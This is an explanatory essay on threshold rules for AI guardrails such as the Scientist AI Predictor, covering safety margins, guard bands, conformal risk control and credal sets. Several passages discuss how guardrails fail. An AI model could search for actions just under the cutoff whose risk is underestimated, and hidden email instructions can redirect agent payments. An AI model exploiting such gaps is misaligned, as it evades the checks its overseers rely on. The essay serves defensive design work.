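# Safety margins, imprecise probabilities and smoothed decision rules around risk thresholds

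## Why a probability cutoff is sensitive to small errors

A probability cutoff is a rule for deciding whether to allow an action by comparing its estimated probability of harm with a fixed value. Emergency planners can apply such a rule to weather forecasts, and AI researchers have proposed it for software that checks what an AI system is about to do. The simplest form, the hard rule, allows every action whose estimate is below the fixed value and blocks all others. With a cutoff of 0.001, it allows an action with an estimate of 0.00099 and blocks one with an estimate of 0.00101.

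Statisticians, engineers and decision theorists have several ways of moving or softening the jump from allowing an action to blocking it at a cutoff. They can start blocking some distance below the cutoff, use a set of probabilities instead of one, or take the worst case over rival models of the world. They can also set separate thresholds for blocking and releasing, reduce permission gradually, or make it partly random. All of these methods give up some useful actions, so whether they are worth using depends on how much harm the jump does, which is often very little.

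### The Scientist AI guardrail

LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing a system called Scientist AI that relies on a cutoff of this kind. Its central component is the Predictor, written Q, a model that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. Ordinary program code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides what the system outputs. The scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail, which estimates the harm a proposed action or answer would cause and blocks it if the estimate is too high. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026.

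Q approximates a posterior, the probability that a prior (a starting belief) and the observed data together imply by Bayes' rule. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent proposes to deploy a software patch and the scaffold compares the predicted harms with preset thresholds. Suppose that 1% of such patches contain a harmful fault, that a test catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones, and that this patch has passed. Faulty patches that pass make up 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all patches, and sound ones that pass make up 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. The posterior probability of a fault is 0.001 / 0.9415, or about 0.00106, so a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.001 blocks the patch. If the prior had been 0.9% instead of 1%, the posterior would have been about 0.00096 and the guardrail would have allowed the patch.

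The formal version of the guardrail compares log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by equal factors, so going from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts for as much as going from 0.001 to 0.002 (about 0.69 in both cases). In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold obtains two estimates from Q before it releases an answer. Both are probabilities of a harmful event that the designers have specified, the first if the system releases the answer and the second if it abstains. The scaffold converts both to log-odds, subtracts the second from the first, and counts a negative result as zero. If the result meets or exceeds a set trigger, the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of the answer.

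LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that the steps work, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure causes harm, so the system abstains. This decision is not sensitive to small errors, because with a cutoff near 0.001, abstaining would still be right even if the harm estimate were a hundred times too high.

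The rule compares two estimates, so an error in either can reverse the decision. Suppose the estimated probability of harm is 0.0001 if the system abstains, and the rule is triggered by a tenfold rise in the odds. The system then withholds any answer that would raise the probability of harm to about 0.001 or more, and it gives an answer estimated at 0.00095. If the estimate for abstaining falls by just 0.00001, to 0.00009, the cutoff falls to about 0.0009 and the system withholds that same answer.

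For a fixed baseline, the log-odds rule is equivalent to a cutoff on the probability of harm. The earlier proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also uses a probability cutoff, with a guardrail that rejects an output if the estimated risk is above a threshold. This form is easier to reason about, and using it doesn't affect the argument.

The estimates will certainly contain some error. Q only approximates the posterior, because computing it exactly would take too much computation, and the posterior itself can be wrong about the world if the data are thin or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but the bound does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes, such as an estimate that accidentally falls on the wrong side of the cutoff. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*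 (2026) repeats this exclusion in plain language.

### Deriving a cutoff from costs

Where should the cutoff be? The standard answer comes from what is at stake. Suppose an action brings a benefit b and loses c if harm occurs, and harm has probability p. The expected value of acting is b − pc, and the value of blocking is zero. Acting is worthwhile when pc is less than b, which means when p is below

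t = b / c.

*Predictability and economic value* traces the model behind this argument to work by Ångström in 1922, and meteorologists still teach it. Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* that a user who can pay C to avoid a loss L should do so when the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. If evacuating a coast costs a tenth of what an unprepared coast would lose in a hurricane, the governor should order the evacuation once the probability of a hurricane exceeds 0.1. For a guardrail, blocking is the precaution, and C is the benefit lost by blocking the action.

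If b = 1 and c = 1,000, then t = 0.001. The harm is a thousand times as bad as the action is good, so the action is worth taking only if it causes harm less than once in a thousand times.

The derivation assumes that the probabilities can be taken at face value. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives this as the main reason to care about calibration, the property that events given a probability of 0.1 happen about a tenth of the time. Calibration is hard to check at a cutoff of 0.001. In 100,000 similar actions, a true rate of 0.0009 gives about 90 harms and a rate of 0.0011 gives about 110, while chance alone moves such counts by about 10 in either direction. It therefore takes roughly 100,000 comparable cases for the expected counts to differ by two standard deviations. A guardrail for rare or novel actions will never have that many cases, so its designers will have to accept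 errors of this size.

### What a wrong decision costs

Since b = tc, the expected value of acting can also be written as (t − p) × c. Acting when p is above t loses (p − t) × c compared with blocking, and blocking when p is below t forgoes (t − p) × c. Either way the regret, the expected value lost compared with the best decision on the true probabilities, is

|p − t| × c.

This is a standard result in the theory of probability forecasts. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) states it per unit of c, and Reid and Williamson used the same cost-weighted regret in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009). The formula depends only on whether the estimate falls on the wrong side of the cutoff and how far the true risk is from the cutoff, not on the size of the error.

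| True risk | Estimate | Decision | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0011 | 0.0009 | allow (wrong) | 0.1 |
| 0.0009 | 0.0011 | block (wrong) | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | allow (wrong) | 9 |
| 0 | 0.0011 | block (wrong) | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | allow (right) | 0 |

An error that narrowly crosses the cutoff causes a loss of 0.1 units, a tenth of what the action was worth. If the true risk is 0.01 and the estimate is again 0.0009, the loss is 9 units, ninety times as much. The guardrail treats both cases the same way because the estimate is 0.0009 in each.

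Wrongly blocking an action and wrongly allowing one are equally bad near the cutoff, but not far from it. Blocking a harmless action loses at most its benefit, 1 unit, whereas allowing an action that is certain to cause harm loses 999. Large underestimates of the probability of harm are therefore the errors to worry about, and a designer who concentrates on the jump at 0.001 may be fixing the less serious problem.

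Small errors look even less harmful when the true risks are spread out. Suppose a million actions have true risks spread evenly between 0 and 0.002, and every estimate is too low by 0.0001. The guardrail wrongly allows the 50,000 actions with risks between 0.001 and 0.0011, at an average regret of 0.05, for a total loss of 2,500 units. A perfect guardrail would have gained 250,000 units from the same million actions, so the error loses 1% of the attainable value. Halving the error would cut the loss to a quarter, because half as many actions would be wrongly allowed and their average regret would be half as large. Something similar holds when the cutoffs vary and the risks do not. Palmer and Richardson report Allan Murphy's result that the value of a forecast, averaged over all cost-loss ratios, equals the Brier Skill Score, which is based on squared errors.

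### When the jump does matter

This reassurance depends on the cutoff being b/c for the action in question, and often it isn't. In the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, designers set the guardrail's trigger conservatively to allow for estimation error, and a separate limit on the risk of the whole deployment is a normative choice. Neither is derived from b and c. A single cutoff also has to serve actions with very different stakes. When the risk equals an imposed cutoff s, the expected value of acting is b − sc, which is zero only if s equals b/c. An action with a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 10 would have a cutoff of 0.1, but the guardrail might use 0.001 for everything. If the action's risk is 0.0009 and the estimate is 0.0011, the guardrail blocks it, and an error of 0.0002 loses 0.991 units of expected value, nearly the whole benefit. If the possible harm is 100,000 instead, the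 same cutoff allows actions with a risk just under 0.001, which lose about 100 units each in expectation, and a slight shift in the estimate determines whether they are allowed. If a law or contract forbids actions with a risk above 0.001, exceeding that limit is also a breach, whatever the expected loss.

Withholding an answer may also carry risk. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option. They say the threshold needs separate analysis when it isn't, for instance when the withheld answer was a warning.

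The regret formula does not count losses from reversing a decision. A system may have to decide about the same action repeatedly, as new information arrives or a long task proceeds. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it has no way to keep those decisions consistent. Its estimates may also vary randomly, because it can answer by averaging over a small sample of possible facts that bear on the question. Suppose an action is dangerous only if a certain fact holds, which has a 1% probability, and that the action then has a 10% chance of causing harm. The overall risk is 0.001. In about 37% of runs, a plain average over 100 random draws misses the fact entirely and returns zero, so the guardrail allows the action. In the other 63%, it returns at least 0.001 and the guardrail blocks the action. Two runs on the same question would disagree almost half the time. The regret formula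 assigns no loss to either decision, because the true risk is exactly at the cutoff. But if each reversal of a half-finished software migration loses 0.5 units, ten reversals lose 5, while ten narrowly wrong permissions at a true risk of 0.0011 lose 1.

An error of the same size can cause a larger loss when cases cluster near the cutoff. If all of the million actions above had a true risk of 0.00105 and an estimated risk of 0.00095, the guardrail would wrongly allow all of them, resulting in about 1,050 harms and a total regret of 50,000 units. That regret is twenty times the loss in the evenly spread case.

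Selection can also cause crowding near the cutoff. An AI model that looks for the most rewarding action the guardrail will pass has a reason to propose actions just under the cutoff, and its search tends to find actions whose risk Q underestimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contains a related warning that highly capable AIs given conflicting goals might get around safety rules by finding convoluted interpretations of them. An average over evenly spread risks is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when someone can choose the cases.

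Sensitivity to small errors also raises a fairness concern. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a paper on fair classification, places the decision boundary where the expected costs of the two possible mistakes are equal. Near that point, the decision hardly affects expected cost, but it can matter a good deal to the person concerned. If two laboratories ask for the same kind of help, with estimated risks of 0.00099 and 0.00101, and only one of them gets it, the other can reasonably ask for a better explanation than a difference of 0.00002 in estimated risk.

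### Ties and near-ties

Bengio and colleagues point out that once the prior and the data are fixed, a statement such as "the posterior probability of this event is below 0.001" is definitely true or false, even if the event itself remains uncertain. They argue that with unlimited computation, the Predictor should get all such statements right, "except for the knife-edge case" in which the posterior equals the cutoff exactly.

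If the cutoff is 0.001 and the posterior is 0.00101, the decision is settled once the error falls below 0.00001, which more computation will eventually achieve. If the posterior is exactly 0.001, estimates can keep getting closer to it and still alternate between the two sides of the cutoff. Either choice has zero regret at an exact tie, so this case is harmless in that respect. In practice, however, computation is finite, so the decision is uncertain whenever the posterior is within the error of the cutoff, and real cases can fall in that band. The paper's remedy is a conservative margin that reflects the size of the error.

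Its other accuracy standard, epistemic caution, is too coarse to catch small errors that cross the cutoff. At a level of 0.001, it counts a low estimate as a failure only if Q is below 0.0005 while the posterior is above 0.001. If a risk of 0.0011 is reported as 0.0009, the estimate passes this test but still leads to the wrong decision.

### Three different aims

People who object to the hard rule may want different things from its replacement. The most obvious is a rule that permits fewer dangerous actions, and a hard rule with a lower cutoff is enough for that. A cutoff of 0.0005 blocks the action whose risk was 0.01 but was estimated at 0.0009. However, the decision still changes as abruptly at 0.0005 as it did at the old cutoff of 0.001.

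Another aim is to reverse decisions less often. A rule can do this by taking the previous decision into account, so that a small change in the estimate no longer changes the decision. This does not help with an action that comes up only once, and it may prolong a mistaken first decision.

The remaining aim is to limit the effect of a small error on any one case, and moving the cutoff cannot achieve this. A rule that uses only the current estimate and returns only "allow" or "block" must switch between them somewhere, unless it returns the same answer for every case. To remove the jump, a designer has to permit intermediate answers or randomize the decision, which may let through some actions that the hard rule would have blocked.

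Blocking everything would meet all three aims at once, at a cost of 1 unit for every harmless action it stops.

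## Conservative margins below the cutoff

A hard rule allows a dangerous action whenever an error puts its estimate below the cutoff. One remedy is to lower the cutoff from t to t − m, where m is the margin. This is still a hard rule, but designers can use the size of the errors to choose m.

### The basic guarantee

Bengio and colleagues give a rule for the Scientist AI, assuming that the Predictor's estimate is within an error bound e of the posterior except in a fraction β of queries. If the estimate for an action is below t − e and the error is no larger than e, the posterior is below t. A guardrail that sets m = e therefore allows an action with a posterior at or above the cutoff only in the exceptional queries, which are at most a fraction β of all queries.

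With t = 0.001 and e = 0.0002, the guardrail allows estimates below 0.0008. An action with a posterior of 0.0011 and an estimate of 0.0009 would pass the hard rule, but this guardrail blocks it. The same rule can also be stated with an interval that runs from e below the estimate to e above it. The guardrail allows the action only if the top of the interval is below t. Sets of probabilities generalize this interval rule.

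The margin only needs to cover underestimates. If the Predictor never underestimates a risk by more than 0.0002, a margin of 0.0002 is enough, however much it overestimates other risks.

The paper doesn't specify the size of the margin for the log-odds version of the guardrail, but it can be calculated from the error in the estimates. If each of the two log-odds estimates can be off by 0.2 (about 22% in the odds), their difference can be off by 0.4. A trigger meant to catch a tenfold rise in the odds of harm is set at a log-odds difference of 2.30. Subtracting 0.4 lowers it to 1.90, so the guardrail should withhold any answer that appears to raise the odds at least 6.7-fold. If both estimates are too low by the same amount, the errors cancel and the margin is larger than necessary.

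### Epistemic caution

For a chosen level ρ, the paper's definition of epistemic caution includes a margin of ρ/2 between a confident estimate and a posterior that contradicts it. The Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ.

A guardrail can use this buffer as its margin. Suppose it sets ρ = t and allows an action only when the estimate is below t/2. Allowing an action whose posterior is above t is then a failure of epistemic caution by definition. If such failures occur on at most a fraction β of queries, the guardrail wrongly allows actions on at most a fraction β of queries. With a cutoff of t = 0.001, it blocks actions with estimates of 0.0005 or more.

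Bengio and colleagues prove that failures become rare with enough training. A failing estimate must be wrong by more than ρ/2, so when nearly all errors are smaller than that, few failures remain. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use. It doesn't establish how much training a given ρ requires. For ρ = 0.1, errors below 0.05 are small enough, but for ρ = 0.001 they have to be below 0.0005. The paper leaves measuring the remaining computational error to future work, so nobody yet has a number to use for e.

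A margin of e shrinks as the Predictor improves, unlike a fixed margin of t/2. If e falls to 0.0001, the guardrail can allow estimates up to 0.0009 and keep the guarantee. But the t/2 rule also protects against any estimate that is too low by a factor of up to two, and errors in very small probabilities may be easier to describe as factors than as differences.

### Where the guarantee fails

The failure probability β is a share of all queries, including those that the guardrail blocks. Suppose β is 0.5% and the guardrail allows 1% of queries. The failures could all be among the allowed actions, so up to half of those actions could have posteriors above the cutoff. If the guardrail instead allows 90% of queries, the same β limits that share to about 0.56%. For a given β, the bound on allowed actions is therefore weaker when the guardrail allows fewer queries.

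If only 0.3% of queries are dangerous, a guardrail that allows all of them still satisfies a guarantee with β = 0.5%, so β has to be well below the share of dangerous queries to be informative. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries, and they mention wide confidence intervals as a precaution where safety is critical. Such queries don't stay rare if an AI model searches through many candidate actions for one that passes, so the margin then has to grow with the number of candidates.

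The guarantee also concerns the posterior, which can be wrong about the world. In the software patch example, with the same test, a prior that puts faulty patches at 0.4% gives a posterior probability of a fault of about 0.00042 after a passed test. If 4% of patches are in fact faulty, the true probability is about 0.0044. A Predictor that computed the posterior perfectly would have e = 0 and need no margin, but the guardrail would allow a patch with more than four times the permitted risk, even with a margin of half the cutoff. More computation doesn't help with this, though better data might.

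An absolute margin can also be too large for a small cutoff. If e is equal to t or larger, t − e is zero or negative and the guardrail allows nothing. With a cutoff of 0.001, an error of 0.001 is enough to cause this, and the Predictor's sampling can easily produce errors of that size. In the earlier example of a danger that depends on an unlikely fact, an average over 100 random draws has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a margin of two standard deviations would be 0.002 and would block everything. With 10,000 draws, the standard deviation falls to 0.0001 and the margin to 0.0002, but this takes a hundred times the computation.

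Dividing the cutoff t by a factor such as 2 or 10 always leaves it above zero. But the estimates then have to be accurate to within that factor, and no factor can correct a sampled estimate of exactly zero.

Finally, a margin moves the jump between allowing and blocking without shrinking it, and in one respect the new position is worse. With a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 1,000, allowing and blocking were equally good at the original cutoff of 0.001. An action with a true risk of 0.0008 is worth 0.2 units, and with the margin, a tiny shift in its estimated risk decides whether that value is gained or lost.

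### Guard bands in measurement

Engineers who inspect manufactured parts have dealt with the same problem for decades. Each part has to be within a limit, but the instrument that measures it is slightly inaccurate. The standard treatment is in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide by a joint committee of metrology organizations, also published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). If inspectors accept every part that measures within the limit, a part that measures almost exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. They can reduce this chance by setting an acceptance limit inside the true one. The gap between the two limits is a margin, which engineers call a guard band.

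Engineers usually make the band a multiple of the standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the measurement error. According to the OIML guide, the international standard ISO 14253-1 uses two standard uncertainties by default. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, a part that measures exactly at the acceptance limit then has a 2.3% chance of being outside the true limit, and parts that measure further inside have a smaller chance. A guardrail with a cutoff of 0.001 and a standard uncertainty of 0.0001 would then allow only estimates below 0.0008.

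That 2.3% applies to each accepted part separately. A factory may care more about the total number of bad parts it ships, and the guide gives an example with ball bearings. Each bearing may wobble by at most 2 micrometres. The average wobble is 1 micrometre and the standard deviation is 0.5, so 4.2% of the bearings are over the limit. The test apparatus has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 micrometres. The manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of all bearings to be both bad and accepted. This requires a guard band of about 0.3 micrometres, so the manufacturer accepts only bearings with a measured wobble of about 1.7 micrometres or less.

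Out of 1,000 bearings, about 42 are bad and the test catches 41 of them. It also rejects about 75 good ones, so nearly two thirds of the rejected bearings are good. Widening the band would catch more bad bearings but also reject more good ones. The guide treats how to balance the two as a business or policy decision that needs an economic analysis.

This band is narrower than the ISO default of 0.5 micrometres because few bearings are near the limit. With this narrower band, a bearing measured just inside the acceptance limit has about a 10% chance of being bad, judging by the measurement alone, even though only 0.1% of all bearings are both bad and accepted. The guide calls the chance for a particular item its specific risk and the chance for a randomly chosen item the global risk. In the Scientist AI guarantee, β is a global risk, so it is a poor guide to the risk of any one borderline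 action.

The band can also go on the other side of the limit when wrongly rejecting something is the worse mistake. In another of the guide's examples, police measure speed with a radar that has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above. A guardrail that might withhold an urgent warning could need a margin on this side.

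Guard bands are harder to apply to a guardrail because they depend on knowing the standard uncertainty. The bearing manufacturer can check a sample with a much more accurate apparatus, and the guide assumes that users have already corrected for any significant systematic errors they recognize. There is no more accurate instrument for checking the posterior. A designer could run the Predictor again with many more samples and compare the results, but that would reveal random error and not a mistake common to both runs, such as a consistent underestimate for one class of chemicals.

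### Setting the margin from held-out cases

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2022) introduced a method, also called conformal risk control, that uses actual outcomes, so the designer doesn't need to know the uncertainty. The designer needs n held-out cases, which have recorded outcomes and played no part in training the system. For a guardrail, each case could be a proposed action with its estimated risk and a note of whether it caused harm.

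The designer chooses a target r for the rate of cases in which the guardrail allows an action and harm follows. The rule is then to raise the threshold as far as possible while

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ r,

where k is the number of harmful held-out actions that the guardrail would have allowed. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, k can be at most 9. The observed rate is then 9/999, or about 0.9%, and the margin is the remaining 0.1 percentage points. Cases can also have losses of different sizes, up to some maximum B. The general condition is

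n / (n + 1) × (average observed loss) + B / (n + 1) ≤ r.

The extra 1, or B, stands for the next case, which the method assumes will turn out as badly as possible. Suppose the designer could see the next case too, and chose the loosest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below r. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most r. Because the designer can't see the next case and assumes the worst, the actual threshold is at least as strict. A stricter threshold can't increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most r.

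The argument requires exchangeable cases, a maximum loss, a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and a setting that is certain to meet the target, such as blocking everything. The third condition can fail. For example, a stricter guardrail might block a backup that would have prevented a later loss of data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that counts each case at its worst loss at the current threshold or any stricter one. This can only raise the measured loss, so the resulting threshold tends to be more cautious.

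As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the result is an average over both the held-out data and the new case. An unlucky set of held-out cases can therefore produce a threshold that is too loose. With 999 cases and a 1% target, and enough harmful cases for the limit of 9 to matter, the true rate would be above 1% for about 46% of possible held-out sets and above 1.5% for about 7%.

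Designers who find this too weak can use an upper confidence bound, a value that the true rate exceeds with probability at most β. For each approach, the table gives the largest number of harmful cases that the guardrail may let through in the held-out data, with β set to 5%.

| Held-out cases | Target | Average guarantee | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0 | impossible |
| 999 | 1% | 9 | 4 |
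| 999 | 0.1% | 0 | impossible |
| 9,999 | 0.1% | 9 | 4 |

For a target of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the designer needs at least 2,995 cases, and the guardrail must not let any harmful ones through.

Because it uses outcomes, conformal risk control accounts for errors in the posterior as well as errors in approximating it, which is an advantage over a margin based on e. But it limits an average rate and doesn't guarantee that each allowed action has a risk below t. Its data must also include harmful examples, or at least have a realistic chance of including them. A company can collect such data for thousands of software patches, but not for answers about toxins, because it would have to wait and see which answers led to deaths.

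### Applications to AI agents

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to protect AI agents from hidden instructions. When an agent pays an invoice, it fills in fields such as the amount and the account number, and text hidden in an email could lead it to enter a different account number. A guardrail scores each field by how strongly untrusted text appears to have influenced it, and allows the field if the score is below a threshold set separately for each type of field. A violation occurs when the guardrail allows a field that untrusted text has changed against the user's wishes.

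They set a 1% target for violations in the fields that determine where a message or payment goes. Across six language models, violations averaged between 0.0% and 0.3%, but utility was only 9.4% to 14.9%. Four methods that used a single threshold for the whole action either exceeded the target, with violations of up to 21.2%, or cut utility to 0.4% on one of the models. Even these results are probably optimistic, because the score in this comparison was computed with access to the attacker's text, which a deployed guardrail would not have.

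A low average violation rate can hide a high rate among the fields that matter most. The fields that determine the destination made up about 12% of all fields. If a guardrail limits violations to 1% across all fields, and every violation is in this group, the rate within the group can reach about 8%. By the same arithmetic, a β of 0.5% can spoil half of the allowed actions.

Rahman and colleagues avoid this by calibrating each type of field separately, but each type then needs enough data. The smallest target that n cases can support is 1/(n + 1). They had 145 to 531 destination fields per model, so the smallest target ranged from 0.2% to 0.7%. For passwords and other credentials they had at most 22 cases at a time, and the smallest possible target averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, so they had to pool these rare fields with others. A target of 0.1%, like the guardrail's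 cutoff, would need at least 999 cases of each type.

Another way to avoid misleading averages is to measure the error rate only among attacks, so that a guardrail can't meet its target just because attacks are rare. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) does this for guardrails made from general-purpose language models. Many of these models return only "block" or "allow", which leaves no threshold to adjust, so the researchers choose among written instructions for the model. They compute an upper confidence bound on the share of held-out attacks that each version misses, discard versions whose bound is above the target, and choose the remaining version that blocks the fewest harmless requests. The bound has to be stricter when they try more versions. On four datasets, the chosen versions consistently stayed within the target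 on new test cases, and they blocked fewer harmless requests when the target was looser.

A threshold can also limit the error rate among only the outputs that the system releases, which is usually what a user cares about. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) tests thresholds from the strictest to the loosest and stops at the first one that fails. Its standard test adds a margin of √(ln(2/β) / 2n) to the observed loss, where n counts only the released cases. With β = 5%, passing requires about 18,400 released cases for a target of 1% and about 1.8 million for a target of 0.1%, even if none of them went wrong. Tighter bounds need fewer cases, but a strict guardrail releases few outputs, so collecting enough cases will be slow.

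### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also calls for AI companies to use a safety margin, though in a much looser sense. Independent experts wrote the Code, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups responsible for this chapter. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

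A company that signs the Code has to define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, for each of the main large-scale risks. It also has to include a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin applies to decisions about a whole model, such as whether to release it, and not to individual actions.

The Code requires the size of the margin to "be appropriate for the systemic risk". The company has to consider possible changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment. It also has to consider weaknesses in the assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, and the possibility that someone will get around the safeguards. The Code sets no minimum, formula or confidence level. It also allows companies to express risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and it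 seems hard to subtract a margin from those.

The main check on the company is disclosure. Before releasing a model, it has to send the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including details of the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

A company could fill the gap with the methods engineers use. Suppose its risk tier begins at a score of 50% on a test of some dangerous ability. If more thorough testing raised the scores of earlier models by up to 8 points, and improvements after release raised them by up to 5 more, a margin of 13 points would be reasonable, and the company would accept a model only if it scored below 37%. Another company might choose 3 points for the same risk and call that appropriate. The AI Office could question the second company's reasons, but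 could not cite a number in the Code that the company had failed to meet.

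## Sets of probabilities in place of a single estimate

The Scientist AI's margin is based on an interval from e below the estimate to e above it. A credal set generalizes that interval to a set of probability distributions, all of which count as admissible beliefs. An event's upper probability is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its lower probability is the lowest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) as an influential account of the theory.

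Suppose the company's records are so poor that any prior from 0.5% to 2% is defensible for a fault in the software patch that passed its test. Bayes' rule then gives posterior probabilities of a fault from about 0.00053 to about 0.0021. The cutoff of 0.001 is inside this range, so the company would deploy the patch under some of these priors and block it under others.

### Why the evidence may not give one number

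In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) opposes credal sets but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No statistics, symmetries or extra computing power would help you work out how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and 54% seems no better supported than 18% or 91%. Walley and others conclude that a belief based on so little evidence should be a range, such as 10% to 80%. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes.

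A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The philosopher James Joyce compares a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who must give one number will probably give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases. With credal sets, the fair coin still gets 0.5, but the coin of unknown bias gets the whole range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a guardrail estimates a risk of 0.0005 both for a patch, based on records of 100,000 similar patches, and for a chemistry answer, based on a loose analogy. A fixed margin treats the two alike. A credal set might give a range of 0.0003 to 0.0007 for the patch and 0.0001 to 0.005 for the answer, so the guardrail could allow the patch and withhold the answer.

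Ranges can arise even from precise probabilities. Suppose an action causes harm only if two safeguards both fail, and their failure probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.0002, well below the cutoff. But if nobody knows how the failures are related, the risk could be anywhere from 0, if the safeguards never fail together, to 0.01, if the more reliable one fails only when the other does. In general, the probability that two events with probabilities x and y both happen is at least x + y − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of x and y.

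A range of probabilities can represent either ignorance of the correct probability or evidence that doesn't determine one. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing the two. The Predictor's computational error is a case of ignorance, because the prior and the data fix the posterior and Q only approximates it. Doubt about which prior to use can be a case where the evidence doesn't determine a probability. The upper probability works the same way in both cases, but some objections to credal sets apply only in the second.

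### The ε-contamination set

One of the simplest credal sets allows for a small chance that the model is completely wrong. The ε-contamination set starts from a distribution that gives harm a probability of p. It contains every mixture of that distribution, with weight 1 − ε, and any other distribution, with weight ε. In the worst case the other distribution makes harm certain, so the upper probability of harm is

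(1 − ε)p + ε.

In the best case it rules harm out, so the lower probability is (1 − ε)p.

A guardrail that requires the upper probability to be below t allows an action only if p is below (t − ε) / (1 − ε). With t = 0.001 and ε = 0.0002, this limit is about 0.0008, so the set acts as a safety margin of about 0.0002. If ε is 0.001 or more, the upper probability is at least 0.001 even when p is zero, and the guardrail blocks every action.

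This makes the set hard to use for rare harms. A designer who sees even one chance in a thousand that the model is wrong about a novel chemical can't allow any answer about it, because the set's upper probability treats harm as certain whenever the model is wrong. A milder version caps the probability of harm in that case at q, which gives an upper probability of (1 − ε)p + εq. With a 1% chance that the model is wrong and q = 0.05, the guardrail can allow estimates up to about 0.0005. However, the designer then has to defend the choice of 0.05, which is probably a guess.

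### Rules for deciding with a set

A credal set doesn't determine which action to take. Suppose again that an action has a benefit of 1 and a probability p of causing a harm of 1,000. Its expected value is then 1 − 1,000p, and the value of abstaining is zero.

Γ-maximin, the most cautious of the standard rules, selects the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set (Γ, gamma) is highest. If u is the upper probability of harm, the lowest expected value of acting is 1 − 1,000u, which is positive only if u is below 0.001. For these two options, Γ-maximin is therefore the same as comparing u with the cutoff.

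In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived this rule from axioms about preferences. Ordinary expected utility requires that a person who prefers one option to another still does so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a certain result. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, their preferences then determine a unique convex set of distributions (one that contains all the averages of its members).

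The weaker axiom allows a pattern of choices that many people make in an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. Γ-maximin fits both. In the worst case, red wins with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 0, while "not red" wins with probability 2/3 and "not blue" with probability 1/3.

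Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares Γ-maximin with several less pessimistic rules:

- Maximality rejects an option if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution.
- Interval dominance rejects an option if even its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of another option.

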